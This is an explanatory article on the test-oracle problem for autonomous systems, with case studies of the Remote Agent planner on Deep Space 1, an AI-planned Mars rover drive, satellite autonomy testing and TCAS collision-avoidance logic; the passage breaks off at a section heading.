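# Emergent behaviour and the problem of defining the correct action for an autonomous system under test

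## Why testers cannot always say in advance what an autonomous system should do

Testing means running a machine or program, called the system under test, under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. For a pocket calculator, the comparison is trivial, because the input 7 × 8 should give 56 and any other output is a fault. For a drone that plans its own route, a car that drives itself or a software agent that works through a task alone, deciding whether an action is right can be the hardest part of the test, because nobody has a list of the right actions to compare against. An action that surprises an expert may be an error or a better solution than the one the expert had in mind.

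### The test oracle

In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct, such as a rule, a mathematical model, another machine or a person. Most testing assumes that an oracle exists, and *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls this the oracle assumption. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker (1982) examined what happens when the assumption fails in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), a paper on testing at Meta, credits that work with the first formal description of the problem.

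A program is called non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning no way to decide whether its output is correct, or if using the oracle would take an impractical amount of effort. The program may be meant to find an answer that nobody knows. It may produce more output than anyone can check, or the tester may misunderstand its purpose and misjudge the results. Autonomous systems can have all of these problems at once. A route planner returns a route that no human has worked out, a single flight contains thousands of small choices, and an experienced pilot may mark down a sound manoeuvre because it looks strange.

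In the standard survey of the subject, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define the problem as distinguishing desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They note that a human must do this when there is no automated oracle. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) lists the survey's four headings: specified oracles, derived oracles, implicit oracles and the lack of any automated oracle.

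A specified oracle comes from a written specification that states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough to check. The tester only has to turn its sentences into checks. A derived oracle takes the expected result from another source. This can be an earlier version of the program, if the new version should behave the same way, or a second program that does the same job. With a second program, the tester gives both the same input and investigates every disagreement, a method called differential testing. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* describes Pankti, a tool that observes a program in daily use and turns the observations into expected results. Derived oracles are limited because an observed result may itself be a fault, a new function has no earlier version, and two route planners can disagree when both routes are good.

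A tester who doesn't know what any single output should be can sometimes still say how two outputs must relate. Suppose a planner returns the route *P(s)* for a scene *s*, and *R* rotates everything by ninety degrees. If nothing in the problem depends on compass direction, then *P(R(s)) = R(P(s))*, which means that rotating the scene should rotate the route and change nothing else. A violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows the best route. This method is called metamorphic testing. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) ranks it with differential testing as the most influential of the partial oracles, which can judge the output for only some inputs. Passing such a test proves little, because a planner that always steers into the nearest wall also satisfies the equation.

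Implicit oracles check for results that are wrong in any program, such as a crash. Engineers at Meta use them to test the reliability of apps and servers, according to *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference*. Implicit oracles can show that a drone's software kept running, but not whether the drone flew to the right place. If there is no rule or reference to check the flight against, a person has to watch it and decide.

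None of these oracles is infallible. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles are heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The newest kind of oracle uses a language model. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) separates three questions about such oracles: what form they take, how they compute pass or fail, and where their authority comes from. None of the fourteen earlier reviews that overlap with it had organised oracles by the source of their authority. For autonomous systems, the third question is the most important, because a simulator, a formula and a panel of pilots can all return a verdict, but the verdict is useful only to the extent that testers have reason to believe it.

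### Automatic and autonomous systems

An automatic system carries out responses that its designers fixed in advance. An autonomous system chooses its own actions from what it senses, without continuous human control. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) say that people tell an autonomous system what to achieve and the system works out how. They class a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even though it may operate intelligently and without human help, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it does.

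The most detailed official guidance on the subject is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which the US Department of Defense issued in September 2025 for the government teams that test military machines. The guidebook defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It covers systems that use no machine learning if their programmed rules are complex enough to drive real decisions, but excludes automatic systems without complex rules.

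The border between autonomous systems and simple automatic ones is not sharp. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) is a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government. It defines as autonomous anything that makes decisions within a given task using information about its environment. That definition includes a landmine with a pressure plate, because the mine determines without an operator whether a target is present. Porter and colleagues see no need for new methods to test such a mine, because everyone understands what sets it off. An earlier paper from the same institute, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), makes a similar point about anti-lock brakes, which act on a simple threshold for one easily understood sensor.

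Whether a system is labelled AI therefore matters less than how many things its choice depends on and how far a tester can follow the path from sensor reading to choice. The label is also unreliable. Porter and colleagues recount that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked weapons programmes to report whether they involved AI, it received no replies, although its own count of programmes that did was several hundred.

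### Emergent behaviour and ordinary faults

Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a system's parts, training and surroundings, without anyone having explicitly written it in. Testers define it slightly differently. The Department of Defense defines it as coherent patterns at the level of the whole system that would be hard or impossible to predict from an understanding of the components. Porter and colleagues focus on interaction, calling behaviour emergent if the parts together produce effects that no part has on its own. They object to using the word for anything unexpected or unwelcome. Teamwork among machines, for example, is emergent behaviour that designers work hard to achieve.

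An ordinary software fault departs from what the designers intended, and an engineer who finds the faulty lines can correct them. A design gap, by contrast, is something the designers failed to account for, and people often mistake such gaps for emergence. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a "shortcut" through a cornfield because its software does not distinguish valid driving surfaces from invalid ones. Anyone who knew about that gap could have predicted the shortcut from the car's software alone.

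When two autonomous machines share a battlefield, the goals and actions that machine A selects can create a situation that never came up in machine B's training, and B may then behave oddly. This can happen even if neither machine has a fault or detects the other. A tester who ran each machine alone would find nothing wrong. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifically warns of this danger, which it describes as unanticipated emergent behaviour resulting from the effects of complex operational environments.

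### Why nobody can write out the right actions

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the state space, which is the set of all combinations of internal condition, surroundings and task in which the system could find itself. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors that may affect an autonomous system, from temperature to sun angle, along with eight terrain factors and seven kinds of background clutter, such as pedestrians and wildlife. If each of these twenty-five factors had just three settings, there would be 3<sup>25</sup>, or about 847 billion, combinations. A simulator that finished a thousand runs every second would need almost 27 years to run them all. The department's own estimate is "billions to trillions" of combinations, and its list also includes enemy actions, friendly forces, distances and timing.

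Sparrow and colleagues also consider the contents of the machine's memory and the courses of action open to it. They conclude that testers can never try even a representative sample, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur. Even with enough computing power to run all 847 billion combinations, a tester would still need to know the correct action for each one to judge the results.

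A behaviour that is desirable in some circumstances is frequently undesirable in others, so a few general rules cannot solve this problem. According to the Department of Defense, a complete requirement therefore has to state both the available actions and the circumstances in which each is correct. Keeping to the right, for example, is correct for a military truck on an American road but dangerous on a British one. The department also imagines a vehicle that keeps learning in service and starts to avoid brown surfaces after getting stuck on fallen branches. This might be useful in a wood but could be disastrous on a mission across brown terrain. A tester who saw the vehicle turn away from a brown patch could not mark the action right or wrong without knowing what the patch was.

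Failures make the correct action depend even more on circumstances. Leahy and colleagues describe a car whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. A monitor can detect the change, but detecting it does not determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. Even with runtime assurance, in which a simpler trusted monitor takes control near a set limit, somebody must already have specified the safe response.

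The remaining obstacle is that people leave some expectations unstated. Military planners describe how a system will operate in a document called a concept of operations, which they write for human readers who can infer the obvious. A human driver, for example, does not need to be told to stay out of cornfields. The designer and the tester of an autonomous system need such expectations in writing. Haugh and colleagues observe that test teams have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both on the test range and in the field. They also find that specifications of autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because their writers reasoned by analogy with human behaviour. Leahy and colleagues similarly complain that we expect a human to do something "reasonable", but that what is obviously reasonable to humans is very hard to set down as requirements.

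The Department of Defense illustrates these problems with a team of systems engineers who must write a requirement that a robot arm avoid the objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. They begin with "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". The tool is an object, so no arm can satisfy both. They might instead forbid contact with the objects on a reference list, but the list cannot include everything that may enter the workspace, and the requirement would allow the arm to hit anything they left out. Or they might strike out each autonomous behaviour as "untestable" or "not specific enough" until only the highest-level requirement is left. The designer then no longer knows what the arm has to do, and the tester no longer has an oracle.

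The department partly blames engineers who lack expertise in autonomy. Engineers with that expertise would surely notice the contradiction about the tool, but they seem less likely to be able to complete the list of objects.

Specifying results and leaving the actions to the machine does not settle which actions are correct. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Although the requirement is precise, a tester cannot use it to judge whether a particular swerve was correct, and checking it takes a long time. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below one per million hours, a tester needs that probability to be no more than 0.05 at λ = 10<sup>−6</sup>. This gives *T*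 ≈ 3 million hours without an accident, or about 342 years for one car driving day and night. A large fleet would be quicker, but Leahy and colleagues object that it would consist of vehicles nobody had yet verified. Engineers therefore break the accident rate down into demands on the sensors, actuators and control software, which again requires them to specify behaviour.

### Perception, reasoning and selection

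Even when everyone agrees that an action was bad, the tester still has work to do. Sparrow and colleagues divide what an autonomous system does into perceiving, reasoning and selecting a course of action. They avoid calling the last step "deciding" because a machine makes decisions throughout, such as whether a sensor signal indicates an object, what kind of object it is and how many there are. A person who says "I see a brown dog" has made the same kinds of decisions without noticing. They concede that the division is partly a convenience, since some approaches to AI have no clear boundaries between the steps.

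In 2018, a test vehicle developed by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Early reports suggested that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action. Sparrow and colleagues, who use this death as their main example, wrote before the official investigation was complete and offer the following explanations only as illustrations. The software might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged the pedestrian's position relative to the road; both would be failures of perception. It might have perceived everything accurately but wrongly calculated that the pedestrian would be clear of the lane in time, which would be a failure of reasoning. Or it might have detected the danger and left the response to the human safety driver, because its designers knew that it raised too many false alarms to brake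 for each one.

All of these cases look the same from outside because the car did not stop. Yet each needs a different repair, and if the design left braking to the driver, the software may not have been faulty. The same paper discusses two collisions in which Tesla cars on "auto-pilot" ran into stationary fire trucks. The radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects while the car was moving, so the designers had the system ignore such returns and made the driver responsible for stationary obstacles. By that account, the cars probably behaved as intended, and a tester who used the design specification as the oracle would have passed them.

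Good actions need as much scrutiny as bad ones. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle whose vision software might make it stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The vehicle would stop correctly at an ordinary stop sign, so a test there would not reveal that it might also stop for a red van or miss a faded sign.

Looking inside the machine, however, creates a new oracle problem at each step. To judge perception, a tester has to know what should be in the system's world model, which is its internal record of its surroundings and its own condition. Sparrow and colleagues stress that this depends on the mission. In their example, a car on an icy road may brake badly even though everything in its world model is true, because the model has no entry for temperature. Comparing the model with the facts would show no error, so the tester would have to know that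 temperature mattered.

### Four possible results

In ordinary software testing, "expected" output means both the output the tester predicts and the correct output. For 7 × 8, both are 56. With an autonomous system the two can differ, so an action can be expected or unexpected and also desirable or undesirable, which gives a test four possible outcomes. Porter and colleagues classify emergent behaviour this way, and the classification works equally well for any action a tester observes.

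An action can be both expected and correct, for example when a robot arm moves around a box and picks up the tool, just as the engineers predicted. This result is reassuring, but a vehicle that stops for anything red would also do the expected and correct thing at a red light.

An autonomous system can do what its designers expected and still act wrongly. The designers of the Tesla system knew that it would ignore stationary obstacles, and they relied on the driver to brake for them. Known weaknesses of this type lead to operating procedures, and Porter and colleagues want testers to assess whether those procedures work. In the Tesla case, testers would check whether drivers actually brake.

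The car in the cornfield is an example of behaviour that is both unexpected and wrong. The tester has to find the cause before anyone can fix it. Possible causes include a coding error, poor training data, an omission from the specification and an interaction between components. Adding training data may not solve the problem, and it can disrupt behaviour that used to be reliable.

Last, an action can be both unexpected and correct. Suppose the arm pushes a loose cloth aside to reach the tool. This breaks the rule against contact with objects, but an engineer watching may well approve. Testers must then decide whether the arm or the rule is wrong, and they cannot use the rule itself to decide. Porter and colleagues insist that a decision is not bad merely because a human would not have made it, and they list solutions people had not considered among the benefits the military hopes to get from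 AI. However, they think welcome surprises are too rare for testers to spend resources looking for them.

A good outcome may be luck. Sound strategies occasionally fail and poor ones occasionally succeed, so the tester has to distinguish a brilliant action from a mistake that happened to work. Porter and colleagues argue that this requires at least a record of the system's inputs and the action it took, and preferably of the steps between, which the system must log itself because no observer can see them. With such a record, the tester can repeat the situation and change one thing at a time. For the arm, the obvious change is to replace the cloth with a glass.

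## Checking the plans of the Remote Agent spacecraft software, 1999

In May 1999, an AI program called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, about seven months after its launch. NASA was using the craft to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine, which pushes weakly but can run for days. Spacecraft controllers normally write every activity as a timed sequence of commands and check each sequence against the craft's known limits. The Remote Agent's controllers instead sent it goals, and the software had to work out which commands would achieve them and when to issue those commands. *Remote Agent Experiment*, the project's technical report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, gives the example of telling the software to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and run the engine for 90 per cent of the time.

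The software's planner turned the goals into a plan, and its executive carried the plan out. A third part, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with models of the craft's components to diagnose failures and suggest repairs. When the executive needed a plan, it gave the planner a start time and the expected state of the craft, then kept the craft idle in a harmless configuration until the plan was ready, typically for one to four hours. The plan consisted of parallel timelines for things such as the camera, the engine and the direction the craft faced, each filled with activities that had a start and an end. The planner added these activities one at a time and checked them against a model of the spacecraft. When it reached a dead end, it undid a choice and tried another.

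The testers had no expected plan to compare with the planner's output. There were billions of possible inputs, and the right plan depended on the state of the craft at the time. The planner also used a pseudo-random number generator to pick among equally open choices, so the same goals could lead to more than one acceptable plan. Because the executive started on each plan as soon as it was due, no human could review it first.

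### An oracle for plans nobody had seen

A planner can fail by producing no plan in time or by producing an incorrect one. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the oracle the team built for each kind of failure.

The oracle for lateness was trivial, since a test passed if a plan appeared within the time limit. Someone still had to decide how often the planner should pass, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with problem size, and a planner will always fail to solve some solvable problems in time. The team wanted the planner to succeed on all of the most likely inputs and on a high proportion of the others.

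The team needed a specification to judge whether a plan was correct. The planner's own model already contained the rules for operating the craft, but checking plans against it would not have revealed errors in the model itself, which most needed testing. If its writers had forgotten that the camera must point at an asteroid before taking its picture, the planner would have scheduled photographs of empty sky, and every one of those plans would have followed the model's rules.

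The team therefore wrote a small, separate set of requirements in first-order predicate logic, a formal notation that a computer can check. Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions, so they did not have to read logic or know how the planner worked. If a plan satisfied the model but broke a requirement, the model was probably wrong.

The model did have a narrower use. By comparing plans with it, the testers could find out whether the planner's search really obeyed the rules it had been given. Each rule in the model says that if an activity A occurs in the plan, then some activity B must also occur and stand in a certain relation R to it, usually one of timing. Smith and colleagues write this as

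A → B ∧ R(A, B)

where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, work through a rule about the ion engine's schedule. Here A is a period of idling, B is a period of thrust, and R is the relation "meets", which holds when A ends at exactly the moment B begins. If the engine idles from 09:00 to 13:00, a period of thrust must start at 13:00. A plan in which thrust starts at 13:05 fails, because the schedule says nothing about the five minutes between. The full rule also requires a period of thrust to end exactly when the idling begins.

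There were more than 200 timing constraints like this, and they kept changing, so Feather and Smith wrote a program that translated them into database queries. The checker loaded a finished plan into the database and ran the queries, which took about two minutes for a typical plan. Checking a plan is far easier than producing one because the checker does not have to search for one.

The checker also exposed subtler mistakes in how the model's writers had encoded their rules. The planner's language was too limited to express some quite simple rules, so the writers had to break each into several smaller ones. The database language was less restrictive, and Smith could often write the original rule as a single query. Running that query showed whether the smaller rules together expressed what the writers had meant.

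A plan satisfies a formula of this kind whenever A does not occur. A plan that never idles the engine satisfies the idling rule, and a plan with no activities would satisfy every rule of this form. Feather and Smith had the checker list these trivial passes separately. For other passes, it reported which activity B had satisfied the rule, so that a tester could see whether the plan had passed for the right reason.

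Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not foolproof, since the requirements may be incomplete or the English versions may not match the logic. The oracle was only as trustworthy as the engineers' reading of the English. If none of them noticed that a rule was missing, more test runs would not have revealed it.

### Choosing the test cases

The team described each planning problem with twenty parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera switch and the time the craft needed to turn. Many of these could take a huge number of values, so a tester who knew the model picked a few for each, often just a high, a middle and a low one. That still left roughly 30 billion combinations, including those that could never occur in operation.

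To cut this number down, the team used all-pairs testing, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Take three parameters with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four cases are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Case | Camera switch | Camera | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | healthy | short |
| 2 | off | faulty | long |
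| 3 | ready | healthy | long |
| 4 | ready | faulty | short |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. The saving in test cases grows quickly with the number of parameters. Smith and colleagues say that a few hundred cases can cover every pair of values in a system with eighty or more parameters, and they needed only 126 for their twenty parameters.

However, a failed all-pairs case is hard to diagnose because it differs from normal operation in several ways. The team added a set of 119 "all-values" cases, each changing one parameter of a baseline known to produce a valid plan. In the small example, if the baseline is ready, healthy and short, the other cases are off, healthy and short; ready, faulty and short; and ready, healthy and long. If one of these fails, the changed value is clearly the cause. This set would miss a bug that appears only when the switch is off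 and the camera is faulty, but case 2 in the table would catch it. Neither set would catch a bug that appears only when the turns are also short.

Further tests of the planner's interfaces brought the total to just under 300 cases. The team ran them on each new release of the software, which came every six to eight weeks, and each cycle took nearly six work-weeks. Running the cases and the oracles took only a tenth of a work-week. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took three work-weeks, mostly because the planner's inputs kept changing, and reviewing results and dealing with bug reports took the rest. The oracles showed that a requirement had failed but not why, so a person had to find the cause.

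Smith and colleagues counted the bugs by type and by the tests that found them:

| Type of bug | All-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Other tests and chance discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two systematic sets together found 88 per cent of the known bugs that led to a late or incorrect plan, but only half of those in the interfaces and the engine. Testing pairs of values helped most where the planner had run out of time. Smith and colleagues suggest that such failures often come from several constraints interacting, which changing a single value is less likely to trigger. They also infer that testing every combination of three values would find even fewer additional bugs than testing pairs did. That is plausible, but the table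 includes only bugs that somebody found.

The systematic tests missed one bug that the team found by luck while integrating the software. It depended on three quantities at once: how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next period for taking navigation pictures began, and how long the craft needed to turn from its thrusting position to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing cannot reliably find such a bug. Testing high, middle and low values does not help much either, because the bug may appear where the three quantities only just fit together. Smith and colleagues point out that an equation relating the quantities would have shown exactly which values to test.

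Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that in 1999, in the last months before the flight, 22 requests for changes to the planner came from outside the formal tests. In the vast majority of these cases, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time. The table shows only one bug of that type found by other means, so it probably leaves out most of these cases.

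Nayak and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tests, which had allowed at most 20 minutes for a turn when real turns could take more than an hour. A shorter schedule also contributed. In March 1999, the managers of Deep Space 1 limited the experiment to about 12 hours of thrust to keep the craft on course for its asteroid, and the team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. The new schedule had no slack between activities, and the planner had to backtrack much more.

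It was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on whether the planner could cope if something failed and it had to make a new plan partway through. A failure could come at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. From their knowledge of the model, the testers identified 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change, and they ran 88 cases at, near and between them. They found two new bugs and worked out from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of start times. The team prepared a procedure for that event. Knowing where the behaviour changed proved more useful here than covering pairs of values, although the testers did the analysis by hand and only after the model had stopped changing.

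By then the team was reluctant to repair even known bugs, because each repair altered software that had already passed its tests. The project's review board turned down six of the last ten proposed changes. It often preferred to restrict the scenario so that the bug would not arise in flight.

### What happened in flight

The experiment began on the morning of 17 May 1999. The day before, the team had given a copy of the planner on the ground what it thought was the same problem. The planner on the spacecraft was soon backtracking significantly more than the copy had, and nobody could see why, but it still produced a correct plan. The team later discovered that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems.

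The ground copy had in effect become another oracle, and it was misleading because its disagreement with the spacecraft looked like a fault when both planners were right. Bernard and colleagues admit that the team's own discomfort was surprisingly similar to the objections that critics of autonomy had raised.

The Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated failure in which the camera would not switch off. It made a new plan that left the camera on, turned the craft towards its asteroids, photographed them and started the engine. At about seven the next morning, controllers realised that the Remote Agent had not switched the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy and the plan was sound, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan.

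Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The executive ran several threads, sequences of instructions that take turns on a shared processor. Two of them, here called A and B, depended on signals from each other. When A had nothing to do, it slept until B sent a signal. To avoid missing a signal that arrived while it was busy, A first compared a running count of signals with the count it had last recorded, and slept only if the two were equal.

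Suppose A has recorded seven signals. It checks the count, finds seven and is about to sleep. At that moment the processor switches to B, which sends a signal and raises the count to eight. The signal can wake only a thread that is already asleep, so it has no effect on A. When A gets the processor back, it goes to sleep without checking the count again. Now A and B are waiting for each other, and neither will ever run again. Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single step that no other thread can interrupt, but the Remote Agent's programmers had left out that protection.

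This could happen only if events occurred in a precise order. Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, said in a news report by John McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. A long run of clean trials can show that a fault is rare under the conditions of those trials, but it can't rule the fault out. Conditions in flight may also have differed from those on Earth, because thread timing depends heavily on the computer and on whatever else it is doing. The most realistic test computers were so slow and so much in demand that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

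Muscettola concluded that software like this needs testing in space as well as on the ground. Bernard and colleagues concluded that engineers should prove such code correct with formal methods, and there was good evidence for that view. Two years before the flight, a NASA group had examined another part of the executive with a model checker, a tool that works through every possible order of events in a simplified copy of a program. The group found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the fault that later occurred in space. Building the simplified copy took about 12 work-weeks, and the search took seconds.

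The group did not check the code that failed, which the programmers wrote after that study ended. After the fault occurred, the group tried to find it over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled those lines and found the deadlock. It helped that several of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

A deadlock of this sort is wrong in any program, so testers can find it without deciding what makes a good plan. The careful requirements for plans were irrelevant to it because they applied to the planner's output, and the failure was in the software that carried out the plan.

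The team wrote a repair, but the managers of Deep Space 1 declined to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They instead accepted a new six-hour scenario, which the team designed and tested overnight. During that run, on 21 May, a message confirming a change in the ion engine's state never reached the Remote Agent, so the software stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Nayak and colleagues call this the correct response. It was correct for the information the software had received, though not for the engine's actual state. The mismatch did no harm, and the experiment met all its formal objectives.

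The planner itself showed no fault in flight. But it had produced only a handful of plans in some 35 hours of operation, and Smith and colleagues say that they still had no objective measure of its reliability.

### Valid plans and good plans

The oracle checked only whether a plan met each requirement, so it could not rank one valid plan above another. Two plans that reached the same goals could both pass even if one left a comfortable margin before each picture and the other left none. A plan that photographed four asteroids when there was time for five could also pass, unless a requirement ruled it out.

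Neither oracle compared the planner's plans with sequences that experienced controllers had written for the same goals, so the tests do not show how far the planner's choices would have differed from the operators'. However, specialists in the spacecraft's various systems did read through records of the commands issued in the normal scenarios, looking for anything improper. Controllers could also use the ground copy of the planner to see roughly what to expect, which mattered because they trusted the planner less than any other part of the Remote Agent.

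Bernard and colleagues argue that operators should stop expecting complete predictability. They say that the combination of pictures requested in flight was new, but that the tests had covered how the planner handled each picture, and that confidence in the parts can build confidence in the whole. Two of the project's own bugs cast some doubt on that last claim. The engine-start bug came from three quantities that were harmless separately, and the deadlock came from two threads that would each have worked if the other had signalled at a different moment.

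### Plans for a Mars rover and a small satellite

More than 25 years later, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which had helped to build the Remote Agent, tried an AI planner on Mars. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes that Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, had planned. Claude used orbital images and data on the slope of the ground to choose the waypoints, the fixed points where a rover takes up its next instructions. Human drivers normally choose these points.

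Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. This tells them much more than checking against a list of logical rules, because the twin predicts where the rover will be and what hazards it will meet. However, the twin can test a route only against the terrain data it has been given, and the variables came from only two drives.

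In this case, people did compare the machine's plan with what they would have done themselves. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* recounts that JPL's engineers reviewed the routes and made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor they divided the route more finely than the model had, because ground-level pictures, which the model did not have, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. The difference therefore reflects the information each side had more than the quality of their judgement. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but its account identifies a specific place where the experts disagreed with the plan, which the Remote Agent's pass-or-fail results could not do. The review was possible because the model planned on Earth, so people had time to check the routes before the rover moved.

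Nobody can review decisions in this way when a spacecraft makes them itself in orbit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap" in which people don't trust such systems because they have had too little testing, and so give them few chances to be tested. They propose closing the gap by testing the software in stages, first in simple simulations, then in more detailed ones, then on the actual flight processor, then with real control hardware attached, and finally in orbit. Where cameras or other sensors matter, laboratory robots can imitate the spacecraft's movements before the flight.

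At every stage, the software's decisions must affect what happens next. Traditional tests often feed recorded data to the flight computer, which shows that the program runs but not what its decisions would lead to. In flight, a "watchdog" predicts when performance is about to decline, and a runtime assurance system blocks or alters commands that would break a safety limit.

Hobbs and colleagues tried the stages on a neural network that steered a small satellite. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the steering commands were calculated, and showed that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

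After the flight, the team repeated the ground tests with the satellite's actual starting conditions, and the results closely matched what had happened in orbit. They could not have done this before the flight because nobody can know those conditions precisely enough days or weeks ahead. They regard pre-flight tests as a guide to trends and limits, not an exact forecast. An operator who expected the satellite to behave exactly as it had in the ground tests would have been as uneasy as the Remote Agent's team was in 1999.

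By measuring angles, a tester can see how well the satellite did as well as whether it passed, but must still decide what counts as correct when two requirements conflict. About 1,250 seconds into the test described in the paper, the Sun came so close to the chosen direction that the satellite could not meet both requirements. The network turned the sensor away from the Sun and broke the 30-degree requirement. The watchdog had begun to predict this violation about 350 seconds earlier. An oracle that simply applied both requirements would have recorded a failure, but Hobbs and colleagues count the manoeuvre as correct because they rank protecting the sensor above pointing it.

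## Computing the correct advice from costs: the ACAS X collision avoidance system

The satellite's testers could settle a conflict between two requirements by ranking one above the other. Ranking is not enough for a system that tells airline pilots how to avoid a collision, because a system that strictly put safety first would alert pilots so often that they would soon stop trusting it. Someone has to decide how much danger justifies an alert. In the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry today, engineers built that decision into a large collection of hand-written rules. For its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), engineers assigned a cost to each outcome and had a computer work out the advice from those costs.

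### The rules of TCAS

The US Congress made TCAS compulsory after airliners collided with other aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS is the last safeguard when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their positions from the replies. It first announces "Traffic, Traffic". If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots, who still fly the aircraft, to climb, descend, level off or limit their vertical speed.

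*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and acts if the time to closest approach and the predicted separation are both below set thresholds. It then calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Finally, it picks the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. In one example, the required separation is 400 feet. "Do not climb" would leave too little, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS advises that rate instead of 2,500.

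The full logic has many more rules, which deal with noisy sensors, several intruders at once, and when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, say that nobody could justify some of these rules any longer. They also mention an attempt to correct how TCAS handles the "critical interval", the period in which the two aircraft might come too close horizontally. The correction caused "unanticipated ripples" elsewhere. TCAS uses the same interval to decide whether to alert, which direction to choose and how strong the advisory should be, so an engineer who changes it to prevent a late alert may also turn some climbs into descents.

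Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*). Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a conference that only a small set of people really understood the rules (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014).

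The straight-line predictions also caused problems. In 2002, two aircraft met over Überlingen in Germany, and TCAS told one to climb and the other to descend. The pilot of the first aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the two collided. Reversing the second aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle that specific situation.

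TCAS also alerts when there is no danger. More than 80 per cent of its alerts in the United States occur during normal operations, and about half occur when two aircraft are deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically. In those cases TCAS follows its rules correctly but gives pilots advice they don't need.

### States, actions, probabilities and costs

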